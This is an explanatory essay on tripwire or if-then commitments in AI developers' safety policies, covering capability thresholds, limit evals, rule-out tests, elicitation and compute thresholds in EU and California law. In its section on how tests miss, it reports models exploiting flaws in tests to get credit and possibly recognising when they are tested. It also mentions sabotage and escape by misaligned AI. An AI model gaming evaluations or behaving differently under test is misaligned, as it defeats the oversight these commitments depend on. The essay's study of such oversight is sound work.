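# Tripwires and early-warning triggers in AI developers' safety commitments

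## What is a tripwire commitment, and why is it tied to a proxy?

A tripwire commitment is a promise by a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) to take a stated precaution if a stated sign of danger appears. The standard example concerns weapons: if a model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model here means a trained AI system of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the leading developers, have all published promises of roughly this shape since 2023. The usual name for them is if-then commitments. The "if" is the trigger, or tripwire: an observable condition that activates the promise. The "then" may be a safeguard, a delay or a halt to training. (The word "tripwire" has also meant a device inside an AI system that shuts it down automatically,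 which is a different thing.)

Tripwire commitments are appealing partly because people who disagree about the danger can make the same commitment. Karnofsky (2024) points out in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* that anyone who thinks dangerous models are coming soon can expect protections soon, and that the commitment should require little beyond testing if those models arrive late or never.

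### The parts of a trigger

Karnofsky worked through the weapons example in detail and deliberately left out the commercial and legal considerations that shape a company's policy. The example has six parts: an indicator, a threshold, a testing schedule, a decision-maker, a response, and a condition for ending the response.

The indicator is what people look at, here the model's ability to advise an attacker interactively through producing and releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The threshold is the level the indicator must reach to count. Karnofsky imagines an attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise, and suggests setting the threshold at a chance of success above 10 percent. He leaves open how much damage makes a weapon "catastrophic", but offers Covid-19's estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths as a reference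 point.

Developers call a line of this kind a capability threshold, meaning the level of a dangerous ability at which their framework requires stronger safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, collects these thresholds in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Most lack numbers like Karnofsky's, and their baselines differ. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry is meaningful help to a novice beyond what the tools of 2021 could give, while Google DeepMind compares against a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline matters because a developer that compared each new model with whatever help people could already get, including from older models, might find a small increase every time and never reach its threshold. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the government-backed *International AI Safety Report*, warn of this in the case of openly released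 models, where small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

A trigger works only if someone checks for it, so the policies set a schedule for testing. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, meaning the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. The first version of OpenAI's policy called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough.

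The developer makes most of the decisions about a tripwire. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models behind the thresholds. At NVIDIA, a business unit leader approves models with the second-highest risk score, and an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's own AI ethics committee, approves those with the highest. The power to decide what happens after a trigger fires is called a control right. Whoever holds it can usually also grant a waiver, which is a decision not to enforce the agreed consequence.

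The response in Karnofsky's example allows the developer to release the model only in settings where a determined attacker would reliably fail to get the advice. It also requires the developer to store the model so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Secure storage is necessary because anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot meet these requirements should not release the model or even keep it. Karnofsky thinks that in practice this probably means pausing development when the first warning signs appear.

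In the weapons example, the halt ends when the safeguards are ready, even if the danger remains. A more recent proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has the same structure. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), he wants common limits that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. Karnofsky also allows for an escape clause. Under wording that METR has suggested, a developer could continue if others were going ahead with comparably dangerous models and it had exhausted other ways of reducing the risk, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky gives no procedure for withdrawing a trigger that fired in error.

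### Why not promise on the risk itself?

Everything in the example is only indirectly related to what people care about. A model's knowledge of biology worries them because it could help someone carry out an attack. Why, then, don't developers simply promise to stop when the risk of catastrophe gets too high?

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", according to AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They also agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model had breached a threshold, and that they could define thresholds using model capabilities, safeguards or the setting of use, as well as estimates of risk. The need to check thresholds pushes developers to define them by a proxy rather than by the risk itself.

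A risk is a probability, so it cannot be observed directly. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. It would still have about a 60 percent chance of going ten years without one (0.95 to the tenth power). If the yearly risk were 0.1 percent, that chance would be about 99 percent. Ten years without a catastrophe is therefore only weak evidence that a developer is careful rather than reckless. Aviation and nuclear power use explicit numerical limits on risk, but Bengio and colleagues report that AI developers' safety frameworks typically do not.

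The probability of harm becomes visible only when harm occurs, and a promise to act at that point is worth little. Bengio and colleagues call the wider problem an "evidence dilemma", because governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

Outsiders also cannot check whether the risk has become unacceptable. The developer knows what went into training, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, and it often has more capable systems than the public has seen. Even if its staff privately concluded that the risk was unacceptable, nobody outside could prove that they had.

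A legislator can still write the risk itself into a rule, as long as some authority has the power to declare that the risk exists. Anthropic has been pitching a draft bill that does this, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI*. Under the bill, the US government could block a model only if it foresaw imminent harm that would cause more than $1 billion in damage or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The cause would have to be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. PYMNTS objects that foreseeable damage of $900 million would not meet the threshold. The harder problem is surely that officials would have to predict damage precisely enough to tell $900 million from $1 billion.

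Economists call a contract incomplete when its parties cannot describe in advance, or cannot prove to a judge afterwards, the state of the world they care about. One remedy is to tie the contract to a proxy, something measurable that tends to move with that state. Some crop insurers pay out when a weather station records too little rain, whatever the state of the harvest, because inspecting every field costs too much and the farmer knows the field better than the insurer does. A farmer whose land stayed dry gets nothing if enough rain fell at the station, and a farmer with a decent harvest may be paid if it didn't. Banks similarly use covenants, which are conditions in a loan contract on, say, the ratio of debt to earnings. Breaching a covenant gives the lender rights before the borrower has missed a payment.

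A safety commitment based on a model's capabilities also relies on a proxy, and it has the same weakness, because those capabilities may not match the actual danger. A model might coach novices very well and do no harm because controls on materials hold. Karnofsky himself notes that restrictions on DNA synthesis, for example, could make a weapon infeasible even for someone with expert advice. Harm might also come by a route that nobody thought to test.

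The capability is also hard to observe directly. The decisive experiment would give ordinary people basic equipment and the model, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers test something easier and infer the rest. Most triggers therefore rely on a test as a proxy for a capability, which is itself a proxy for a risk.

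Unlike a loan covenant, which has a lender who wants it kept, a voluntary safety commitment has no such counterparty. The developer makes the promise to the public at large, chooses the test, and usually grades it too.

### False alarms, misses and lead time

A smoke detector relies on a proxy for fire, because it responds only to particles in the air. Burnt toast can set it off, which is a false alarm. A miss occurs if the detector stays silent while a fire smoulders behind a closed door, or sounds only after the stairs have caught fire. Lead time is the interval between the alarm and the arrival of the danger, which here is when the way out closes. The maker sets the detector to sound at much thinner smoke than would hurt someone asleep, and this gap in smoke level is the safety buffer. A wider gap gives more lead time but also more false alarms. How many minutes a given gap provides depends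 on how fast the smoke thickens.

Under its 2023 policy, which it has since rewritten, Anthropic aimed to set its trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute level that concerned it, and to test each time effective compute grew fourfold. A model just under the trigger at one test could then grow fourfold before the next and still be below the level of concern by a factor of 1.5, which left room for training that continued during testing. This reasoning depends on danger rising in step with compute, and on somebody knowing roughly where the dangerous level lies.

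### The proxies in use

Six kinds of evidence currently serve as triggers, or have serious backing as candidates.

- Training compute. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and some existing rules already use it to decide which models need extra risk management. Models now also gain ability from extra computation while they answer, which a count of training compute leaves out.
- Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Pachocki put GPT-4 at about 0.91 on OpenAI's logarithmic scale and expects further "transformative capabilities" somewhere around 0.68 to 0.7. He concedes that step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without moving the figure.
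- Test scores. xAI and Magic, two smaller developers, lean heavily on numerical benchmarks, while most others mix scores with judgement. Several developers add an alert threshold, a lower score that should give warning before the model reaches the capability threshold.
- Human trials. For Claude 3, Anthropic compared people who used the model without safeguards to people who had only internet search, on harmful questions about biology. It found what it believed was a minor gain in accuracy, and some saving of time.
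- The pace of AI research. Anthropic has a threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the speed at which AI capabilities improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a company filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic declared the threshold met, on the strength of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.
- Incidents. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, the company cited two signs of growing risk: a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and preliminary evidence that a coming model might cross a capability threshold.

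Proxies that can be measured early tend to be weak evidence of any particular harm. Compute is known before the model exists, but it doesn't show whether the model will know virology or tax law. An incident is about the most direct evidence available, but it comes only after something has gone wrong. Human trials fall somewhere between the two, and they are expensive and slow. The research-pace trigger is unusual because Anthropic declared it met based on a forecast. This gives more lead time but makes the declaration even harder for an outsider to check.

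### Where the idea came from

METR, working with Karnofsky and other collaborators, introduced the concept in 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policies". Anthropic published the first one that September, with safety levels loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework.

The Seoul summit turned a practice of a few companies into an international expectation. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the sixteen signatories of 21 May 2024, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below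 its thresholds. Governments went less far, with twenty-seven nations agreeing to work together on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

By December 2025, METR listed published policies from ten of the original sixteen companies and two others. The six missing from the list were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Nine of the twelve policies have capability thresholds, and eight have conditions for halting development.

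Karnofsky's primer of September 2024 gave the general form of "if-then commitments", a phrase he credits to an earlier paper: if a model has capability X, then mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or development if it needs time to put them in place. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and had encouraged companies to adopt such policies. He did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He also did not think the form suited harms that build up through many small incidents, because it works best where prevention is feasible.

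He hoped that regulators would take over commitments that had proved practical, perhaps within about two years, and to some extent they have. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, although each developer still describes its own thresholds.

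In the same primer, Karnofsky judged that even the best models were not close to any of the tripwires then under discussion. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that it had designated Astra as the first model to meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI believes that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

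## How do developers test whether a dangerous capability is near?

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company's alarm about Astra began with a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. Developers take four steps to turn a concern about harm into a test result they can act on. They describe how a model could cause harm, decide what ability it would need, choose tests for that ability, and set a score that will prompt them to investigate further. A mistake at any step carries through to the trigger.

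### From a threat model to an alert threshold

A threat model is an account of how an AI model could lead to a particular harm. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes one for biological weapons, in which someone with the right expertise could plausibly make certain weapons on a modest budget, without materials that are especially hard to get. Few people have that expertise, and very few of them would want to use it this way. An expert might also be able to guide a novice remotely by message, picture and video, although researchers were still testing this when Karnofsky wrote. If a model could guide novices as an expert would, everyone with access to the model would have an expert adviser.

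The account assumes that a would-be attacker's main obstacle is a lack of advice. If practical laboratory skill matters more, even a very knowledgeable model gives the attacker little help.

The capability threshold restates this account as a description of what a model can do. In Karnofsky's version, the model can advise a novice as effectively as a human expert could. The tests cover easier tasks that any such model should be able to do, such as answering multiple-choice questions about laboratory work.

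An alert threshold is a score on one of these easier tests that prompts a fuller investigation. Suppose specialists typically get 140 of a test's 200 questions right. The developer might set the threshold at 100, so that it starts investigating before its models catch up with the specialists. Crossing the threshold doesn't show that a model is dangerous, so the sensible response is to run better tests and start preparing safeguards.

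Anthropic drew this distinction after setting a trigger too low. Its 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for models that reached a set level of "autonomous replication and adaption", roughly the ability to survive and spread without human help. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company decided in October 2024 that this level of ability did not call for those safeguards. By that judgement, the original threshold would have raised a false alarm if a model had reached it. Anthropic turned the threshold into a "checkpoint", which prompts more testing and faster preparation.

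### What makes a good tripwire?

Developers can imagine many more dangerous abilities than they have the resources to build triggers for. Karnofsky observed that companies had published their early thresholds without explaining how they chose them, and he proposed five criteria for choosing thresholds.

- The ability should fit a plausible threat model. A model that had it, if widely released without special safeguards, would add to the risks that society already faces.
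- The safeguards should be hard to put in place. If a quick, cheap fix exists, the developer should apply it as soon as the risk looks even somewhat plausible, and needs no if-then commitment.
- The possible damage should be very high. Karnofsky looked for a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing over $10 billion.
- The description should be clear enough to guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could in principle run.
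- The ability might emerge relatively soon. Karnofsky mostly stuck to things that some humans can already do, and that a remote worker could do through a computer.

The damage criterion rules out many capabilities because Karnofsky applies it after allowing for society's response. A model that was very good at fraud might cause some early losses, but banks would then spend more on detecting fraud, perhaps using the same kind of AI. He also wants safeguards to prevent more expected damage than they cost, including the cost of delaying useful applications. On this reasoning, removing a 5 percent chance of a $100 billion loss would be worth up to $5 billion.

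Biological weapons easily meet the criterion for damage, since Covid-19 is estimated to have caused trillions of dollars in economic damage. It is less clear that cyberattacks do. Karnofsky cites an estimate of $10 billion for NotPetya, a destructive attack in 2017, and notes that many years have no attack on that scale. He thought the case for his two cyber tripwires was probably weaker than for some of the others, but a model's cyber capabilities alarmed OpenAI in August 2026.

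He acknowledges that all this is rough. None of the threat models behind his list had yet led to an in-depth public report, and he expects judgement calls about likelihood and acceptable risk to play a large role no matter how much research people do.

According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, OpenAI's framework covers a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and net new, and its harm is either instantaneous or irremediable. Mowshowitz objects that this limits the framework to specific, named things that somebody can measure. Karnofsky's list has a milder form of this limitation, because he wants every tripwire to point towards a test. Neither approach sets a trigger for a danger that nobody knows how to test for.

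A risk can also have a workable test but no trigger. Karnofsky proposes a tripwire for AI that dramatically increases the number of people persuaded per dollar. Testers could show some volunteers traditional campaign material, have others chat with an AI, and compare how the two groups plan to vote. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework when revising it. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company instead handles persuasion through measures such as restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

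### Limit evals

When Karnofsky wrote, most tests in use were far easier than the dangerous tasks they stood for. A model that can answer questions about biological weapons may still be far from reliably coaching an amateur to make one. He proposes starting instead with the hardest test that a developer could in principle run and use within about a year. For biology, the model would have to guide an amateur through all of a safe task that is as difficult as making a weapon.

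A developer could estimate how much a model would help people do dangerous laboratory work by running a trial with harmless tasks. The tasks would resemble the hardest parts of the real work but be short enough to be practical. One group of participants would have the model, and a control group would have only search engines and textbooks. Both the success rate and the difference between the groups matter. If the model doubles the success rate from 1 percent to 2 percent, the comparison looks alarming, but almost everyone still fails.

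The Nth Country Experiment is a loose precedent for such tests. Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists fresh from their PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without access to classified information. Karnofsky mentions the experiment when discussing a more advanced tripwire, for AI that could bring a second-tier state weapons programme up to the level of the best experts. For cyberattacks, he suggests giving the model to professionals and asking them to break into organisations that have agreed to take part. The professionals would leave sensitive data alone and disclose how they got in.

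Limit evals are slow and expensive, so much of their value lies in helping testers design cheaper tests. Testers look for a skill that a model needs to pass the limit eval. For example, to coach an amateur through a failed experiment, a model must work out from a description what went wrong, and testers can check that in writing within an afternoon. A model that can't do it will probably fail the limit eval too.

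A cheap test can give early warning only if a model must be able to pass it before it can have the dangerous capability. Participants in a trial can draw on their own knowledge, look things up and try again, so they might succeed with help from a model whose written answers were mediocre. A developer that has never run the limit eval, which tests for the dangerous capability directly, is guessing how well its cheap tests predict the result.

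Karnofsky argues that if a model passed a limit eval, nobody would have a practical way to show that it lacks the dangerous ability. Passing wouldn't prove that the model was dangerous, since a controlled trial differs from a real attack. But the developer should arguably assume a strong possibility that the ability is present and act accordingly, even if doing so is a considerable burden.

### The wording of the current triggers

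In 2024, Karnofsky complained that the companies' thresholds left too much room for interpretation. Google DeepMind's threshold depended on whether a model was "significantly enabling" a non-expert, OpenAI's on whether it provided "meaningfully improved assistance", and Anthropic's on whether access to it would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophe. The developers have since rewritten their frameworks, but most of the triggers still require judgement. The table uses the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 and the second version of OpenAI's framework.

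| Developer | What fires the trigger | Number or judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, basic weapons | The model can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a chemical or biological weapon | Judgement |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | The model can stand in for a world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit | Judgement, with numbers describing the team and the specialists |
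| Anthropic, misaligned AI | It is plausible that a heavily relied-on AI system could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Judgement |
| Anthropic, automated research | Models can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace because of automation | Numbers that depend on estimates |
| OpenAI, High | The model could amplify existing routes to severe harm | Judgement |
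| OpenAI, Critical | The model could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm | Judgement |
| Google DeepMind | The model reaches a "critical capability level", with alert thresholds to give warning | Judgement for the level, test scores for the alerts |
| xAI | The model answers 1 in 20 or more restricted queries, or is dishonest in 1 in 2 or more cases on a test called MASK | Numbers |

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, specialists who number perhaps in the hundreds worldwide, and a weapon that could do at least as much harm as Covid-19. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. These details narrow down what Anthropic is worried about, but they don't set a test score. The company acknowledges that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model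 has crossed a threshold.

The threshold for automated research looks more precise. Like a tripwire that Karnofsky proposed, it is met if AI can do the work of the top research teams at competitive cost, or if AI capabilities start to improve dramatically faster. Anthropic defines "competitive cost" as within a factor of five and "dramatic acceleration" as double the rate of progress. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and three times as much efficiency, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate would mean making two years of progress in one, which is a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

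Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The difficulty is that Anthropic has to estimate how fast AI would have improved without much help from AI, and then decide whether automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the difference from the actual pace. It has reworded the threshold twice since rewriting the whole policy in February 2026. In April it clarified that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because doubling an input need not double the rate of progress. In July it decided that the acceleration branch would not apply if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. A shortage of chips could therefore keep this branch from being triggered while AI did a growing share of the research, although the other branch might still apply.

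The policy also lets the company act on progress that it "observe[s] or expect[s]". Zinner reports that in November 2026, Anthropic published an assessment concluding, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. A day later, the company declared in a filing that the threshold had been met. Both conclusions can be true because the filing relied on a forecast.

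Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the more dangerous Critical level, it must also reduce them during development, whether or not it plans a release. But the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework has no details of the capability tests, so readers can't tell from it what score would lead to a High rating.

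Google DeepMind most clearly separates defining a danger from warning that it is near. It describes the danger in words, as critical capability levels, and sets alert thresholds on test results to warn that a model may be approaching one of those levels. This seems sensible, since a test score can give useful warning even where it would define the danger poorly.

xAI is the only one of the four to state its limits as simple pass marks, which an outsider with the same test could check. However, they measure what the model does with its safeguards on, and not what it is able to do. A model could know everything a weapons expert knows and still pass by refusing 96 requests out of 100. Nor is a pass all that reassuring. If every attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 64 percent chance of getting at least one. As for MASK,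 which tests whether models lie under pressure, a model that was dishonest in 49 percent of cases would be within the limit. An exact number makes a commitment easier to check, but it may be a lax number or measure the wrong thing.

### Rule-out tests

A rule-out test is an easy test that a dangerous model should pass, so the result is reassuring only if the model fails. For example, a model that can't answer basic questions about growing a pathogen can't give much help to someone who wants to grow one.

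Suppose a developer's staff think there is a 10 percent chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. They have a test that a dangerous model would pass 95 percent of the time and a harmless one 30 percent of the time. If the new model fails, the chance that it is dangerous falls to just under 1 percent. If it passes, the chance rises to only about 26 percent, because the model was much more likely to be harmless to begin with.

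Now suppose harmless models have improved, and 95 percent of them pass too. The estimate stays at 10 percent whatever the result, so there is no longer any point in running the test.

Vague thresholds did little harm while models were failing easy tests. As Karnofsky notes, a model that does badly on such tests is far from the threshold under almost any interpretation of its wording. Once models pass, the easy tests no longer help, and people have to decide what a word like "significantly" means in the threshold. The developer can then honestly report only that it can't rule the danger out. OpenAI used almost those words about Astra in August 2026.

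Anthropic had reached a similar point earlier, in two fields. In biology, the company said that the available tests could neither rule out a high risk nor demonstrate one, according to the Italian news report *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026). This made it hard to use the thresholds as clear red lines for building public agreement. In AI research, Anthropic (2026) judged in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold at the time for automating entry-level research work. But it added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

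### Who has to prove what?

When developers report that they "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability, the model may be harmless or very dangerous. The next step depends on whether the burden is to prove that the model is safe or that it is dangerous.

Anthropic's first policy relied on tests specified in advance. In October 2024, the company replaced these with an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the thresholds, reasoning that fixed tests might miss new risks or be triggered by capabilities well below the level of concern. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025, Anthropic could store or release a model with its ordinary safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. It therefore needed stronger safeguards whenever it couldn't show that a model wasn't dangerous, even if it didn't believe that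 the model was.

The current policy is less consistent. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI applies as soon as serious sabotage is "plausible", which is a low bar. But its threshold for automated research applies only if the company determines that the model or the trend has met one of the two conditions.

This difference can decide whether a threshold is triggered. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. If plausibility were the standard for that threshold, METR's opinion would have been enough to trigger it.

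When a developer can no longer argue that its model is incapable of harm, it needs other grounds for arguing that the model is safe. According to Anthropic, the first safety arguments about sabotage can be fairly simple and rely on what the model can't do. Later ones will probably need evidence that the developer would catch the model if it attempted sabotage, and that the model isn't inclined to try. For biological risks, the developer would argue that its safeguards are hard to get around and its weights are hard to steal.

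Unlike a capability test, these arguments can justify releasing a very capable model, but outsiders will find them harder to check than a test score. Anthropic warns that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment, and it thinks third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate.

Requiring developers to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability also means that some harmless models will be restricted, because the developer can't rule the capability out. That is probably acceptable if the restriction is a filter on questions about pathogens, but much harder to accept if it is a halt to training.

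### How tests miss

So far the difficulty has been that a pass proves little. A failure can mislead too, if the model could have passed.

Tests most often underestimate a model because of weak elicitation, meaning that the testers did not get the model's best performance. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It believed the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. These techniques can make a large difference. For example, a model that solves a problem on 20 percent of attempts has about an 89 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts, so a tester who allows only one attempt may badly underestimate what an attacker who keeps trying could do.

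Developers can reduce the risk of missing a dangerous capability by trying harder to elicit it during testing. Anthropic's original policy set aside 1 percent of compute for elicitation. In 2024 the company replaced this with a requirement to match the effort it would expect from potential adversaries. It also lengthened the maximum gap between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. Even after thorough testing, someone may find a better elicitation technique once the model has been released and the developer has already relied on the result.

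Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limit of its assessment that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Monitoring models in actual use can supplement the tests, but it provides evidence only after deployment.

Cheating also makes scores ambiguous, because a model sometimes exploits a flaw in a test to get credit without doing the task. METR found this when it estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A time horizon is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's estimate was 11 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the attempts in which the model had cheated. A trigger set at 40 hours would have fired on the two higher estimates but not the lowest.

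Testers can read through the attempts, remove the ones with cheating and fix the flaw, but they still have to decide what the cheating shows about the model's ability. Counting it as failure rates a resourceful model as weak, which makes little sense when the worry is about hacking, but counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Publishing all the figures is more honest than choosing one, though a trigger that depends on a single number needs a rule, agreed beforehand, about which figure counts.

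Even without cheating, a test suite eventually becomes saturated, meaning it has too few hard tasks to tell more capable models apart. A score near the top may then show only that the test has reached its limit. METR considers time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A model with a 20-hour horizon could therefore look much like one with a 200-hour horizon, and a developer that set its trigger at 100 hours could not rely on it to fire.

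Testers can write longer tasks, but skilled people have to attempt them first to time them, which takes a month for a month-long task. Karnofsky suggests limit evals as a backstop in case capabilities advance quickly. These are also slow, so a developer that starts designing one only after models saturate its existing tests will probably be too late.

Another option is to rely less on test suites and give outsiders access to evidence from inside the company. For its review of the July models, METR received a private version of Anthropic's report and a large amount of other unpublished data. Anthropic could remove non-public information from what METR published, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the removed material. Even with this access, METR's conclusion about whether the models had crossed the early-warning threshold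 was no firmer than "plausible".

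## Can training compute or perplexity serve as a trigger?

Most capability tests need a model that is at least partly trained. A developer can estimate training compute in advance and forecast the finished model's perplexity from much smaller runs. But neither measure shows whether a model has a specific capability, so using either as a trigger means assuming that more powerful models are generally more dangerous.

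### Compute lines in law

Regulators count training compute in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers that may have fractional parts. By a common rule of thumb, the total is six times the number of weights in the model times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it trains on. A model with 100 billion weights would take about 9 × 10^24 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, and about 1.2 × 10^25 to train on 20 trillion.

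The European Union's AI Act classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk and imposes stricter requirements on their providers (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024). California's Senate Bill 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and includes the compute used for later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

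The EU's compute threshold creates a rebuttable presumption: the law treats a model that crosses it as posing systemic risk unless the provider shows otherwise. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can include arguments that the model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For instance, a company could submit poor test results if an inefficient training run had produced a weak model. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the classification stands. A provider can later ask for a reassessment of a designation, but only on new grounds and after at least six months.

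This gives providers a way to contest a false alarm, which Karnofsky's weapons example lacks. The burden of proof is on the provider, which makes sense because it knows the model best. Under the Act, the Commission can also address misses by designating a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, or by changing the threshold. California has no comparable procedure for contesting a model's classification, but a false alarm there is a fairly small burden on the developer because the consequence is mostly paperwork.

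Researchers who favour compute thresholds generally want to use them only to select models for further scrutiny. Koessler and colleagues call training compute a "very imperfect proxy for risk" and would use it as an initial filter, then use capability thresholds to decide which safeguards a model needs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) likewise recommends using compute to select models for notification and testing, and warns against choosing safeguards based on compute alone.

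### Effective compute and retesting

Developers have used growth in compute to decide when to test their models again. OpenAI first set its interval at a doubling of effective compute, and Anthropic first set its at a fourfold increase. Google DeepMind, in its first framework from May 2024, aimed to test at every sixfold increase.

Effective compute also counts improvements in training methods. If a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, using methods three times as efficient as its old ones, the effective compute is 6 × 10^25 operations. The developer can estimate the adjustment by working out how much compute the old methods would have needed to predict text equally well.

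These intervals can be short. If effective compute grows ninefold in a year, it doubles in just under four months, quadruples in about seven and a half, and grows sixfold in nearly ten. Google DeepMind also planned to test after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, because a model can improve a lot after its main training run.

Raw compute is easier to verify, since an outsider with access to records of chips and running time could check it. Effective compute is a better guide to progress, but only the developer has the experiments needed to estimate it.

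### How compute thresholds miss

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date as training methods improve. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The uncertainty range was about 5 to 14 months. At the central rate, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. The same drop would take about 17 months at the fast end of the range and almost four years at the slow end.

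Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, meaning that the compute needed for the same result halved every six months. The pace may have increased since. OpenAI's figures show a steep improvement in pretraining during 2026, although the company attributes it to investment in compute as well as long-term research.

Legislators could keep lowering the compute threshold, but it would then cover more and more ordinary models. Epoch had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends a mechanism for updating the threshold, but this helps only if someone can tell whether to raise or lower it.

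Training compute also excludes the compute used to run the model after training, but a model may solve a harder problem if it can reason for an hour instead of a minute, or if someone runs a hundred copies and keeps the best answer. The same weights could therefore be fairly safe when a casual user runs them but dangerous if an attacker has a data centre.

Distillation, or training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, lets a developer get some of the larger model's skill for far less compute. Suppose a model with a trillion weights took 10^26 operations to train. Using it to write 10 billion tokens of worked answers takes about 2 × 10^22 operations, at two operations per weight per token. Under the AI Act's preamble, compute spent on generating training data counts toward the smaller model's total, but in this example it adds only 1/500 of the EU's limit.

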